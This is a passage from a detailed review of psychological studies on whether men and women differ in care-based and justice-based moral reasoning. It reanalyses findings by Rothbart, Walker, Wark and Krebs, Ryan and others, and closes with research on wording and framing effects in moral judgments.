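|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average woman | .65, justice | .35, care | .41, care | Care |
| Average man | .70, justice | .38, care | .54, justice | Justice |

The two students agree on the first two questions and fall on opposite sides of .50 on the third. Predominance scoring then classifies her as care-oriented and him as justice-oriented. Across all three questions, her average justice proportion is .47 and his is .54.

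The real students' results followed a similar pattern. Because most gave mainly justice reasons on the Heinz dilemma and mainly care reasons on the intimacy dilemma, those two answers usually cancelled out, and the student's own dilemma decided the overall score. On that dilemma, justice predominated for 57% of the men and 28% of the women, close to the overall figures of 61% and 22%. The overall difference between the sexes therefore depends largely on the one question for which every student chose a different conflict.

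The cut-off at .50 enlarges the difference further. If the proportions for the students' own dilemmas follow bell curves with the reported averages and standard deviations, about 58% of men and 30% of women should be above .50, which is almost exactly what the researchers found. With a cut-off of .30, the same answers would give about 88% and 74%, and the gap would shrink from 28 points to 14. A cut-off separates two overlapping groups most sharply when it falls between their averages, and .50 is between the women's average of .41 and the men's of .54.

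Still, men and women differed on this question even without predominance scoring. A gap of .13 is about 0.7 standard deviations, which psychologists would consider fairly large. On the same bell-curve assumption, a randomly chosen man would have a higher justice proportion than a randomly chosen woman about 69 times out of 100. That is a noticeable tendency, but many women use more justice reasons than many men.

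### Principles of care

Unlike Lyons, Rothbart and colleagues coded a statement as both care and justice if it contained both kinds of reason or stated what they called a principle of care. One student said, "You shouldn't get involved if you don't care about the person." This is a general rule, which suggests justice, but it is about caring for someone. Another student thought people should base decisions about intimacy on both their upbringing and their feelings.

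Such statements show that care and justice are not mutually exclusive. The two might also differ only in phrasing. The psychologist John Broughton had argued in 1983 that supposed care responses might be reducible to principles. If everyone's care reasons could be restated as rules without losing anything, researchers might need only one category.

Rothbart and colleagues replied that care and justice reasons also occur separately and vary with the situation. About two-thirds of the students' statements about Heinz expressed justice, and nearly the same proportion of their statements about the intimacy question expressed care. If the two categories were interchangeable, the balance between them should not reverse from one dilemma to the other.

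This is good evidence that the coders detected a real difference, but they might have detected a difference in subject matter. A coder who marked every mention of laws as justice and every mention of a partner's feelings as care would find the same reversal, because students talk about laws when asked about burglary and about partners when asked about sex. Better evidence that the codes capture ways of reasoning would come from care and justice reasons about the same subject, such as those of two students who discuss the law against theft but see different moral points in it.

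Double coding also complicates the proportions. If five of ten statements express only care, three express only justice and two express both, then five of the ten statements contain justice, a proportion of .50. But the coder has assigned twelve codes, five of them for justice, which gives .42. Rothbart and colleagues don't explain which total they used. If they divided by the number of statements, a justice proportion of .65 doesn't imply a care proportion of .35, because some of the justice statements also count as care.

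Only 4% of the students used a single orientation on any particular question, and none did so throughout the interview. Double coding may partly explain why one-sided answers were much rarer than in Lyons's sample, but the length of the interviews could also matter. Suppose 80% of the reasons a person thinks of are care reasons, and each reason is independent of the others. She has a 33% chance of giving only care reasons if she gives five, and less than a 4% chance if she gives fifteen. Interviewers who encourage people to elaborate will therefore find fewer who seem unable to see the other side.

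### Kohlberg's dilemmas and people's own conflicts

Walker, de Vries and Trevethan (1987) compared answers to Kohlberg's hypothetical dilemmas with answers about conflicts from the respondents' own lives. They scored both sets of answers for moral stage and moral orientation.

Researchers disagreed about what such a comparison should show. According to Wark, Gilligan thought the difference in orientation between the sexes was pervasive and so should appear in both types of dilemma. Walker and colleagues cautioned that Kohlberg's stories come with the issues already laid out, which may hide how respondents would have constructed the problem themselves. Gertrud Nunner-Winkler, by contrast, had argued in 1984 that Kohlberg's dilemmas set care against justice and should therefore bring out both. If she was right, the dilemmas would give a person with a strong orientation every opportunity to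 show it.

On Kohlberg's dilemmas, Walker and colleagues found that women and girls made more care judgments than men and boys on only two of the nine, one of which was the Heinz dilemma. Even that may overstate the difference, because nine independent tests at the 5% level would give at least two positive results about 7% of the time if there were no real differences. In 1986 Langdale had reported a clearer sex difference on hypothetical dilemmas, but she scored only the resolution of each problem. Walker and colleagues pointed out that she had left out its construction and evaluation.

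Walker and colleagues found no difference in moral stage between hypothetical and real-life dilemmas, and concluded that a person's stage is consistent across different contents and contexts.

Orientation depended more on what the conflict was about. Women reported more personal and relationship-based conflicts than men, and Wark notes that such conflicts drew more care judgments than other real-life dilemmas in Walker and colleagues' study. In Oregon, Rothbart and colleagues found a sex difference of .13 on the students' own dilemmas, but only .05 and .03 on the two questions that were the same for everyone. They don't report which subjects the women and the men chose. If more women talked about relationships and more men about breaking rules, this could explain part of the larger difference.

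How consistent a person appears also depends on the measure. Wark lists the studies by Walker and colleagues, Lyons, and Pratt and colleagues as examples of the different procedures researchers have used to measure consistency in orientation. A man with the average scores for men in Oregon would have justice proportions of .70, .38 and .54. He would be inconsistent by predominance, because he favors justice, then care, then justice again. He would be consistent by Gilligan and Attanucci's five classes, because neither orientation reaches three-quarters in any of his answers and all three therefore fall in the middle class.

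### Children, adolescents and two kinds of dilemma

Donenberg and Hoffman (1988) studied 69 middle-class children and adolescents from the American Midwest. They divided the participants into a younger and an older group, gave them abstract and interpersonal moral dilemmas, and scored the answers by Lyons's method.

The girls used care significantly more than justice, while the boys in both age groups used the two about equally. Donenberg and Hoffman saw support for Gilligan's view that the two orientations are related to gender, but the boys' results contradict the claim that males favour justice. The Oregon men were also close to balanced, with an average justice proportion of .54. The evidence for a male justice orientation is therefore weaker in both studies than Lyons's first results had suggested.

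Responses to the interpersonal dilemmas also differed with age. Younger participants emphasized care, while older ones leaned more towards justice. A shift towards justice with age would fit poorly with Gilligan's view that childhood gives one orientation a lasting weight. But the two age groups consisted of different people, so the study can't show that any one child changed. Older children may also be responding to more of what is in the dilemma, such as agreements and obligations in a quarrel between friends that younger children overlook.

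Donenberg and Hoffman compared the sexes and age groups on total scores and on each dilemma separately. These comparisons show how groups differ, but not whether the children who gave the most care-based reasons on an abstract dilemma also gave the most on an interpersonal one. Testing that would require comparing each child's scores across dilemmas.

### New conflicts in the same words

All three studies varied the content of the dilemmas. Rothbart and colleagues compared dilemmas about burglary and intimacy, Walker and colleagues compared Kohlberg's stories with events in people's lives, and Donenberg and Hoffman compared abstract problems with interpersonal ones. None presented the same facts in different words to see whether people's reasons changed.

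Other things changed along with the conflict. In Oregon, the Heinz question told a stranger's story, with a beginning and a crisis, whereas the intimacy question asked in general terms how a person makes decisions. The students also answered the Heinz question first. Talking about law and property might have made them think of rules, or they might have turned to feelings as they grew more comfortable with the interviewer. Order alone is unlikely to have produced a drop of about .30 in the justice proportion, but the design can't separate its effect from that of the conflict. The researchers could have separated the two by starting half the interviews with the intimacy question.

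The closest any of these studies came to a wording change was changing the sex of the main character in the Heinz dilemma. Rothbart and colleagues noted that earlier researchers had varied the content of Kohlberg's dilemmas only in this way. Donenberg and Hoffman found that the change had no effect on moral reasoning. Replacing Heinz with a woman changes a fact, so it isn't framing in the strict sense, but the drug, the price, the marriage and the threat to life stay the same.

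With 69 participants, however, this result can't rule out a moderate effect. If half of them heard about a man and half about a woman, the study was likely to detect a difference only if it was about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. The Oregon women and men differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation on the same dilemma.

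## Conflicts people report from their own lives: Wark and Krebs, Haviv and Leman

In Lyons's first study, Gilligan and Attanucci's 1988 study and the last part of the Oregon interviews, people chose the conflict they talked about. The data therefore can't show whether a difference in care shares came from the conflicts people chose or from how they reasoned about them.

Wark and Krebs (1996) tried to separate the two causes. They recruited 55 women and 55 men at a Canadian university and gave them the Heinz dilemma and its sequel, in which a police officer has to decide whether to report Heinz. Each student also described two real-life conflicts, a "personal" one that directly involved the student and someone important to them, and an "impersonal" one that did not.

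### Which conflicts women and men chose

Wark and Krebs sorted the real-life conflicts into four types. Philosophical conflicts were about issues such as abortion, war or capital punishment. Antisocial conflicts were about resisting a temptation or reacting to someone else's wrongdoing, and prosocial conflicts were about helping or loyalty. In social pressure conflicts, friends or parents wanted the student to do something.

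Wark reports in her doctoral thesis that five times as many women as men described a prosocial personal conflict, twice as many men as women described an antisocial one, and equal numbers of each described social pressure. Both sexes gave more care reasons about prosocial conflicts than about the other types. Women had higher care scores than men across all the personal conflicts, but the difference disappeared once Wark and Krebs took the type of conflict into account.

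To see how large a gap such choices can create, suppose 50 women and 50 men choose conflicts in the proportions Wark and Krebs found, and everyone who discusses the same type of conflict uses the same share of care reasoning.

| Type of conflict | Women | Men | Care share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 25 | 5 | 70 |
| Antisocial | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Social pressure | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Average care share | 48 | 28 | |

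The women's average is 20 points higher, although no woman reasons differently from a man with the same kind of problem.

Wark's 1992 master's thesis has the same design and the same numbers of women and men, and it appears to be an earlier account of the same study. It shows how the students' answers were distributed. Wark called an answer primarily care if it scored above 60 and primarily justice if it scored below 40.

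| | Primarily care | Mixed | Primarily justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohlberg's dilemmas, women | 4% | 16% | 80% |
| Kohlberg's dilemmas, men | 4% | 18% | 78% |
| Impersonal conflict, women | 26% | 24% | 50% |
| Impersonal conflict, men | 22% | 8% | 71% |
| Personal conflict, women | 68% | 14% | 18% |
| Personal conflict, men | 28% | 26% | 45% |

The women and men gave nearly identical answers to Kohlberg's dilemmas, where they had no choice of subject. On the personal conflicts, the women's average care score was 69 and the men's was 39. Students also chose their own impersonal conflicts, but women and men chose similar types, and their care scores didn't differ significantly. So the large gap appeared only where the sexes had chosen different subjects, as we would expect from the confound.

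*Gender Differences in Moral Reasoning: Stable or Situational?* (1993) dealt with the problem by using only dilemmas about parenting. Some dilemmas came from the researchers and others from the participants, and the dilemmas varied in difficulty, importance and personal relevance. Women and men didn't differ in their use of care or justice. The researchers concluded that differences in orientation come from people's current life situations, not from stable characteristics of women and men.

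### When the choice is part of the orientation

Controlling for the type of conflict can also discard some of the evidence for a person's moral orientation. Gilligan's claim was about how people see moral problems, and a person who is asked for a significant moral conflict has to decide which of her experiences count as one. If care matters more to her, she may think first of a friend she failed to help. In that case, her orientation determined the type of conflict she reported.

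Sorting the conflicts raises a related problem, because a conflict's category depends partly on how the person describes it. Suppose a student finds out that a friend has been shoplifting. Wark and Krebs would call the conflict antisocial if she described it as a question of whether to report a theft, but prosocial if she described it as a question of how to help a friend in trouble.

This problem is more serious in the 1992 analysis, where Wark sorted the personal conflicts into care, justice and mixed types using definitions very close to those the coders applied to the students' reasons. After she controlled for these types, the F value was 0.08 for sex and 72.33 for type of conflict. But if a conflict counts as a care conflict because the student described it in terms of trust and responsibility, we would expect the student's reasons to be about trust and responsibility too. The later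 division into prosocial and antisocial conflicts is less circular because it refers more to what happened.

In her doctoral thesis, Wark looked for the reasons behind the choices. She asked 60 students to read descriptions of several types of conflict and rate them on seven-point scales. Men reported more experience than women with conflicts about someone else's wrongdoing (4.9 against 3.6), and women rated conflicts about helping as more significant than men did (6.2 against 4.6). Men and women were equally willing to discuss the conflicts, so the women weren't simply more comfortable writing about friends and family.

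The difference in experience didn't last into Wark's third study, where women reported slightly more experience of such wrongdoing than men, but the gap was not statistically significant. The difference in how significant women and men found conflicts about helping was also too small to be reliable in the second and third studies on their own, but it pointed the same way in all three and was clear when Wark combined them. Women therefore seem to attach more weight to these conflicts. Gilligan claimed more than this, but it is still a difference in what people find morally important, and it would lead women to choose such conflicts more often.

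### Identical descriptions for everyone

Giving everyone the same conflict removes the effect of people choosing which conflict to report. The 60 students who rated the descriptions also wrote down the issues they saw in each of six types of conflict (two prosocial, two antisocial and two involving social pressure). Wark and Krebs published this study in 2000 as *The Construction of Moral Dilemmas in Everyday Life*, and the thesis contains the details.

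The students listed 1,031 issues. Wark and her assistants classified 37% of them as consequences to oneself, 24% as concern about others, 20% as relationships and 19% as upholding justice. Women and men didn't differ overall in the kinds of issue they listed.

The students largely repeated what was in the description they were given. Over a third of the issues they listed for the conflict about helping concerned care for others. For the conflict between one's own wishes and parents' expectations, 44% concerned making one's own decisions. Wark compares this to showing people a picture of a tree. They say they see a tree, though different people notice different things about it.

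About half of the 60 students listed the same type of issue for at least three of the six conflicts, sixteen did so for at least four, and nobody did so for all six. Fifteen students mentioned caring for others at least three times. Caring for others made up 14% of all issues, and the thesis gives an average of 12 issues per student, or two per conflict. If students had picked issues at random in the overall proportions, about 11 of them would have mentioned caring at least three times. However, the total of 1,031 issues implies about 17 per student, which raises the expected number to about 21. The fifteen students are therefore weak evidence that some people look for care across different conflicts.

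Wark asked another 15 women and 15 men for full moral judgments, because listing the issues in a conflict isn't the same as deciding what to do about it. They answered Kohlberg's two dilemmas and three others adapted from conflicts that earlier students had reported. In one, a professor presents prejudiced views in lectures and expects students to endorse them in exams. In another, a student's younger sister has revealed that a cousin sexually abused her, and the student must decide how to help her without disrupting the family. In the third, a student must either follow their parents' house rules or move out.

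These are the average care scores, with the standard deviation for the whole group in the last column:

| | Women | Men | Everyone | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohlberg's dilemmas | 24 | 23 | 23 | 11 |
| Prejudiced professor | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Abused sister | 72 | 61 | 67 | 19 |
| Parents' rules | 58 | 41 | 50 | 16 |

The average differs by about 60 points between the conflicts involving the professor and the sister. The change of dilemma accounts for about 82% of the variation among a student's own scores, by the same rough measure that gave 52% for the Oregon interviews. Wark chose these conflicts because the students who first reported them had given mostly care reasons, mostly justice reasons or an equal mixture, so the contrast is stronger than it would be in a random set of moral problems.

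Men and women differed significantly only on the dilemma about parents' rules, where the gap was 17 points, a little more than one standard deviation. The gap can't be the result of men and women choosing different subjects, because everyone read the same description. Wark suggests that the women may have been closer to their parents or valued that relationship more, in which case the students were imagining different families as they read.

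The thesis abstract reports no overall gender differences across the three studies, but that oversimplifies the results of this one. Women averaged 7.5 points higher across the four scores, a statistically significant difference that came mainly from two dilemmas. With only 15 people of each sex, the study was likely to miss any difference smaller than about one standard deviation on a single dilemma, so the 11-point gap on the dilemma about the sister could be real.

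The students disagreed more about the parents and the sister than about the professor, where the scores hardly varied. A researcher would therefore learn little from the professor dilemma about which students lean towards care, even with careful coding.

### Two conflicts of each kind

In the third and largest study in the thesis, Wark returned to real experiences but limited the choice of subject. She asked 40 women and 40 men for two antisocial conflicts and two prosocial ones. The antisocial conflicts had to be about a temptation and a wrong committed by someone important to the student. The prosocial ones had to be about conflicting demands from different people and whether to take responsibility for helping someone. Each person also responded to Kohlberg's two dilemmas, for a total of six. The questionnaires usually took two hours or more, and over 100 students volunteered before Wark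 had 80 complete sets.

Students gave more care reasons about the prosocial conflicts than about the antisocial ones or Kohlberg's dilemmas. The type of dilemma accounted for about 51% of the variation among a student's own scores (F = 81.04). Wark found no evidence that women and men differed when they described the same types of conflict (F = 0.50).

Wark's instructions may have produced some of the difference between types of conflict. She asked for decisions about "helping someone important" in one case and about violations of rules, laws or fairness in another, and those words suggest care and justice. Wark answers that the students also raised points the instructions hadn't mentioned, such as trust and empathy in the prosocial conflicts and punishment in the antisocial ones. The students therefore did more than copy the instructions, but the instructions could still have influenced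 them, because a request for a conflict about helping can bring trust to mind without using the word.

The students rated Kohlberg's dilemmas at 6.2 for care and 4.7 for justice, on scales from 0 to 7, yet most of the reasons they gave were justice reasons. Wark thinks the follow-up questions may be responsible. Kohlberg's interview includes questions about whether Heinz has a duty to steal the drug, whether people should do everything they can to obey the law, and whether lawbreakers should go to prison or otherwise face punishment. When the students discussed their own conflicts, they answered open questions about what was at stake and what options they had considered. Kohlberg's dilemmas and the real-life conflicts therefore differ in their follow-up questions as well as their content. The prosocial and antisocial conflicts had the same follow-up questions, so comparing them doesn't have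 this weakness.

The ratings also support scoring care and justice separately, as Gump, Baker and Roll's questionnaire does. Correlations between care and justice ratings of the same dilemma ranged from about 0 to −.21, and none were significant. If students thought of the two as opposites, those who rated a dilemma high on one should have rated it low on the other.

### How many people counted as consistent

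None of the 80 students fell into the same one of the five classes on all six dilemmas, and only two met the usual, more generous standard of the same or neighbouring classes. Consistency was higher between two dilemmas of the same type:

| Pair of dilemmas | Same class | Same or neighbouring class |
|---|---|---|
| Kohlberg's two | 43% | 90% |
| The two antisocial conflicts | 38% | 75% |
| The two prosocial conflicts | 28% | 68% |
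| Random answers, all classes equally likely | 20% | 52% |

Higher consistency within a type of problem does not by itself show that people have a stable orientation within that type. If nearly everyone gives justice reasons about both of Kohlberg's dilemmas, two different people will agree almost as often as one person agrees with himself. In the 1992 data, about 79% of the answers to Kohlberg's dilemmas were primarily justice. At that rate, one student's answer to the Heinz dilemma and another student's answer to the sequel would both be primarily justice roughly 62% of the time. Wark attributes the higher consistency to the similarity of the dilemmas.

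Haviv and Leman gave 58 students four dilemmas and also found that orientation depended on the dilemma. If all the students answered all four, the dilemma accounted for roughly 35% of the variation among a student's scores (F = 29.96), which is less than in Wark's studies but still a large effect. Only three students were consistent, even when answers in neighbouring classes counted as consistent.

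Haviv and Leman also found an interaction between the dilemma and gender role, the degree to which people describe themselves in terms traditionally associated with men or with women. Changing the dilemma affected people differently depending on their gender role. A single preference for care or justice wouldn't produce that pattern.

In the 1996 study by Wark and Krebs, only 8.5% of the students had the same score on all three dilemmas. According to Wark, none of them viewed all the dilemmas in predominantly care-based or predominantly justice-based ways. This is hard to reconcile with the figures in the 1992 thesis unless "predominantly" had a stricter meaning. In the thesis, 78%, 71% and 45% of the men gave primarily justice answers to the three kinds of dilemma. If those answers were unrelated, about a quarter of the men should have given primarily justice answers to all three.

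The counts of consistent students mean more beside the numbers we would expect if every student landed in the five classes at random:

| Study | Students | Dilemma scores each | Same or neighbouring classes throughout | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wark, 1992 thesis | 91 | 3 | 35 | 21 |
| Wark, identical descriptions | 30 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Haviv and Leman | 58 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Wark, six dilemmas | 80 | 6 | 2 | 1 |

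Only two of the 80 students were consistent across all six dilemmas, but this is weaker evidence against Gilligan than it sounds. One or two would be consistent by chance, so it's hard to tell from this number alone how much stability there was. The counts do rule out a large group of students whose scores hardly change. If even a third of the 80 had been like that, Wark would have found more than twenty of them.

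The choice of conflict affects consistency as well. Wark and Krebs found that men's orientations were more consistent than women's. In the 1992 thesis, 47% of the men and 30% of the women had all three scores in the same or neighbouring classes. Both sexes gave mostly justice reasons about the Heinz dilemma. The men tended to choose personal conflicts that led to fairly similar scores, while the women chose conflicts about which people of both sexes give care reasons. The men may have looked more consistent because their own conflicts were more like Kohlberg's dilemmas.

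### Whether people kept their rank

All these counts require a person's scores to be nearly equal, so they can't rule out the weaker kind of stability, in which people only keep their rank. A student who was always ten points more caring than the average student in Wark's second study would score about 33 on Kohlberg's dilemmas, 16 on the professor, 77 on the sister and 60 on the parents. Those scores cover three classes, so she would count as inconsistent even though her leaning relative to other students never changed.

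Correlations are the right test of this idea, and Wark's master's thesis reports them for three kinds of dilemma. The last column shows each correlation after correcting for disagreement between coders, using the correlations between the two coders' scores.

| Pair of dilemmas | Correlation of care scores | Corrected for coder disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kohlberg's and impersonal | .07 | .09 |
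| Kohlberg's and personal | .08 | .09 |
| Impersonal and personal | .43 | .55 |

A student's care score on Kohlberg's dilemmas barely predicted his or her score on a real-life conflict. Coder disagreement can't explain this, since correcting for it hardly raises the figures. Some of the explanation is probably that scores on Kohlberg's dilemmas varied little, because about four-fifths of the students gave primarily justice answers. With about 90 students, a correlation of .07 is also compatible with a true value of up to about .27.

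The correlation between the two real-life conflicts is much stronger, and it is the best evidence in these studies for a lasting orientation. With that many students, the true value probably lies between about .25 and .58. Women scored higher than men on both conflicts, but that doesn't fully explain the correlation, which was .48 among the men alone. It was .23 among the women, but the difference between these two correlations could easily be due to chance.

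Gilligan could point out that the correlation appears where people constructed the problem themselves, and that an orientation has less to affect when Kohlberg supplies the problem. But a form of the confound from the start of this section could also explain the correlation. The students chose both real-life conflicts, and a student who tends to remember family quarrels may have described one each time, then scored high on care both times because the subjects were similar. To separate the explanations, a researcher could check whether the correlation remains among students whose two conflicts were of different types.

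Wark's second study removes choice altogether. The thesis gives no correlations between its four dilemma scores, but the method used above for the Oregon interviews can estimate their average. The typical variance among students of the same sex on one dilemma is about 197. After removing the effect of the dilemma and each student's general level, about 180 remains. The difference of 17 is the average covariance, which gives an average correlation of about .09. The same figures predict an F value of 6.8 for gender, close to the 6.98 Wark reports.

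So among people who read identical descriptions, those who were more care-minded about one conflict were hardly more care-minded about the next. Thirty students are too few for a firm conclusion, and the true average correlation could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about .3. Answers about the professor were also nearly uniform, which left little variation to correlate with other answers. Still, the estimate is well below the .43 for self-chosen conflicts, as we'd expect if part of that correlation came from people choosing similar subjects twice.

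### The average difference between women and men

In 2000 the psychologists Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde published a meta-analysis of gender differences in moral orientation, combining the results of earlier studies. They expressed each difference as d, the gap between men's and women's averages in standard deviations, which is negative when women scored higher. Overall, d was −.28 for care and .19 for justice.

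The sex differences in care and justice scores are both small. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen woman would score higher than a randomly chosen man on care about 58% of the time, and the man would score higher on justice about 55% of the time. Sex accounts for about 2% of the variation in care scores and 1% in justice scores.

The studies that found no gender difference had too few participants to rule out a small one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of .28, a researcher comparing one score per person would need about 200 women and 200 men. Wark and Krebs had 55 of each, and Wark's later studies had between 15 and 40. Their results do count against the large difference that Lyons's first figures suggested.

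Jaffee and Hyde also examined whether features of the studies, called moderators, might explain why some found larger gaps between women and men than others. Together, the moderators explained 16% of the variance in effect sizes for care and 17% for justice. These figures are compatible with Wark's finding that the dilemma accounts for half or more of the variation in a student's scores, because they describe variation in the gap between the sexes, not in individual scores. A change of dilemma can strongly affect everyone's reasoning without changing that gap. In Wark's second study, women and men both scored about 18 points lower on the professor dilemma than on Kohlberg's dilemmas, and the gap between them stayed close to zero.

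For the same reason, d cannot show whether individuals' orientations are stable. If the women traded scores among themselves on a second dilemma, and the men did the same, d would not change, but a person's first score would no longer predict their second. And if women and men had identical averages, d would be zero, but each person could still keep the same orientation for life.

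## The same conflict with a friend or with a stranger

In a 1999 study, Crandall, Tsang, Goldman and Pennington gave every participant the same two conflicts, as Wark did, using American custody disputes. In the Baby M case, a surrogate mother who had signed a contract to give up the baby wanted to keep her. In the Kimberly Mays case, a baby had gone home from hospital with the wrong family, and her biological parents went to court over her years later.

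Ryan (2003) reports in her doctoral thesis in psychology, *A Gendered Self or a Gendered Context?*, that the surrogacy case drew justice reasoning and the baby switch drew care reasoning. Men favoured justice slightly more than women did, and women favoured care slightly more, but the case predicted people's orientation better than their sex did.

This design removes self-selection, but it still changes the content, because a broken contract and a hospital's mistake are different moral problems. Ryan also repeats a criticism she made with a colleague, Sissons, that the description of the surrogacy case emphasised lawyers and contracts, while the description of the baby switch emphasised the relationships between the people involved. Participants may have been responding to the cases or to how the researchers described them. Describing each case both ways would have separated these two effects.

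### Who is asking for the book

To isolate the effect of closeness, researchers have to keep the conflict the same and change only the other person involved. Walker had found more care reasoning about relationship-based conflicts, but his participants had chosen those conflicts themselves. Ryan, David and Reynolds (2004), in *Who cares?*, compared reasoning about a friend with reasoning about a stranger and found that participants were more likely to take a care-based approach with the friend.

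A coding scheme like Lyons's almost guarantees some of this effect, because one of her five care categories is keeping or repairing a relationship, and people usually have no relationship with a stranger. Closeness can also change other facts about the problem, as a dilemma from Ryan's thesis shows.

You are a student at the Australian National University (ANU), about to borrow a book at closing time. A student from a TAFE college, which offers vocational courses, needs a different book for an assignment due tomorrow. Getting a library card would take a week, so the student asks you to borrow the book on your card and promises to return it soon. You will have to pay if it comes back late or not at all.

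Now suppose a friend is asking. You are closer to her, but you also know where she lives and whether she returns things, so the favour is less risky. You therefore have less reason to mention the fine, and Lyons's scheme codes worry about a fine, with no other reason given, as justice. The share of your reasons coded as care could rise because the favour is safer, even if you care no more about a friend's assignment than about a stranger's.

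In one of Ryan's studies, 45 psychology students read a version of this story in which "Person X" gets the request from a student at the same university or at another one. They rated from 1 to 9 how important various considerations would be to Person X.

| Student asking for the book | Care considerations | Justice considerations |
|---|---|---|
| Same university | 6.81 | 6.28 |
| Another university | 5.34 | 6.48 |

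Care ratings were about 1.5 points lower for the outsider, and justice ratings were almost the same. A care share alone would not have shown that the difference was mostly in the care ratings. The students seem to have thought that Person X owes an outsider less kindness, but not that rules matter much more when an outsider asks.

Still, the participants were predicting someone else's reasons. Ryan treats their ratings as evidence of norms, meaning shared expectations about how people ought to reason in a given situation. Concern about risk could also affect the scores. Ryan counted being able to trust the other student as a care consideration and avoiding fines as a justice consideration, but someone worried that the book won't come back might mention either.

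### The same text after a different task

Ryan then gave everyone the same dilemma, with the same TAFE student, and tried to change only whether readers saw that student as one of their own group. She drew on self-categorization theory, which holds that people belong to many groups at once and the situation affects which one they have in mind. An ANU student would share a group with the TAFE student when thinking of herself as a tertiary student, but would see the TAFE student as an outsider when thinking of herself as an ANU student.

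Before reading the dilemma, participants worked in small groups on what they believed was a separate study. Some had to argue that tertiary education, including TAFE, prepares people better for a career than training on the job does. Others had to argue that the ANU offers school-leavers better opportunities than Canberra's other tertiary institutions. Participants then read the library story, described the problem and what they would do, and listed five factors they had considered.

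Because participants wrote a list of factors, the coders didn't have to divide the answers themselves. They sorted the factors by Lyons's scheme without knowing a participant's sex or earlier task. When they independently coded a random tenth of the factors, they agreed on 86%. Since care and justice were fairly evenly balanced overall, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.7.

The average care share was 63 after the tertiary education task and 44 after the ANU task, with 35 people in each condition. This 19-point gap is about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but with samples this small the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 31 points. The first group gave an average of 3.1 care reasons out of five and the second gave 2.2, a difference of about one reason per person. Because the average care shares fall on either side of 50, predominance scoring would record this difference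 as a change from care to justice.

Nothing in the dilemma accounts for the difference. The participants were both tertiary students and ANU students throughout, and they learned nothing new about the person asking for the book. The result is therefore close to a framing effect in the strict sense, except that Ryan varied what people did before reading the dilemma rather than its wording. Besides reminding participants of their group, arguing that their university was better than its rivals might have made them less generous towards a student from one of those rivals. Everyone did a task first, so we can't tell whether the first task raised the care share or the second lowered it.

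### When a sex difference appears

A third condition in the same experiment made participants think about gender. Men in all-male groups had to argue that men are still real men, and women had to argue that women are not the weaker gender. Both then read the same library dilemma as everyone else. Each participant also rated how similar they felt to the TAFE student, from 1 to 9.

| Participants | Felt similarity | Care share |
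|---|---|---|
| Tertiary education task | 5.43 | 63 |
| Gender task, women | 5.33 | 61 |
| ANU task | 3.77 | 44 |
| Gender task, men | 3.45 | 30 |

The 31-point gap between women and men after the gender task is roughly 1.2 standard deviations, if scores varied about as much as in the other two conditions. Jaffee and Hyde's average difference for care, across many studies, was .28 standard deviations. Ryan found no significant sex difference after the other two tasks. The interaction between sex and task was significant, which is stronger evidence that the gap depended on the task than one significant difference and two non-significant ones.

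Ryan concludes that sex differences in orientation appear when people have their gender in mind and follow the norms that go with it. An earlier study in her thesis supports the idea that such norms exist. She told 38 high-school students about a library user called either Susan or Matthew, and they expected care considerations to matter more to Susan (6.62 against 5.42) and justice considerations to matter more to Matthew (7.12 against 5.75). This is compatible with Donenberg and Hoffman's finding that the main character's sex made no difference, because they studied participants' own moral reasoning, while Ryan asked participants to predict someone else's.

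However, the women and men were asked to argue for different claims, which could explain part of the gap. A man who has just defended the claim that men are still real men might be reluctant to write about kindness a few minutes later. Ryan acknowledges that the task brought stereotypes to mind along with gender, and recommends repeating the experiment with a more neutral reminder of gender.

The similarity ratings fit her explanation well, since the groups that felt closer to the TAFE student also gave more care reasons. But participants rated similarity after listing their factors, and writing about helping a student in trouble may have made some of them feel closer to that student.

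### A change of preamble that did nothing visible

The experiment was Ryan's second attempt. In the first, she gave 102 students questionnaires that differed only in the preamble, where she told them she was interested in them as tertiary students, as ANU students, or as men or women. When she later asked which of these descriptions mattered most to them at that moment, their answers were not significantly related to the preamble they had read.

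Ryan therefore compared participants by the description they had chosen. Those who saw themselves mainly as tertiary students had an average care share of 71, compared with 38 for those who saw themselves mainly as ANU students. The gap is larger than in the later experiment, but the evidence is weaker. Ryan points out that people who habitually think of themselves as part of a broad group may also habitually reason from care, in which case the result would show a stable trait. Participants had also chosen their descriptions after giving their reasons.

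Ryan randomly assigned participants to read different preambles to the same dilemma, so comparing those groups would test the effect of wording. She doesn't report their care shares. If the shares were about equal, as the failed manipulation suggests, a brief change in how the researcher addresses the reader may be too weak to affect orientation.

In both experiments, each person answered the dilemma only once, so we can't tell whether people would have kept their rank. Ryan mentions a 1986 study in which Ford and Lowery asked people to rate how much care and justice had figured in their thinking about three conflicts from their own lives, and to rate the same conflicts again three to four weeks later. Women's care ratings were more stable than their justice ratings, and the reverse was true of men. That gives some support to Gilligan, though people may simply have remembered how they had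 described a conflict the first time.

### Killing one or saving five

Most research on wording in moral psychology concerns people's verdicts. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, gave participants dilemmas in which one group of people or another would die. Half the participants read versions phrased in terms of killing and half in terms of saving, with identical outcomes. The wording strongly influenced their choices. In a well-known dilemma of this kind, a runaway trolley will hit five workmen unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will hit one. People are more willing to divert the trolley when the question mentions saving the five than when it mentions killing the one.

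In a second study, Petrinovich and O'Neill changed the order and context of the dilemmas. Order affected the answers when all the dilemmas were of one kind, but had no major effect in two other series. The researchers concluded that framing effects on moral choices are not always large and do not always occur. Later researchers also found order effects. Andow (2018), in *Are Intuitions About Moral Relevance Susceptible to Framing Effects?*, cites six papers that report them, published between 1996 and 2015.

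The wording of the answer also matters. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, presented 15 short stories online and asked whether the act in each was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". Participants were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy. This is less troubling than the difference between killing and saving, because the four words don't mean the same thing, and someone can believe a frightened man did wrong without blaming him.

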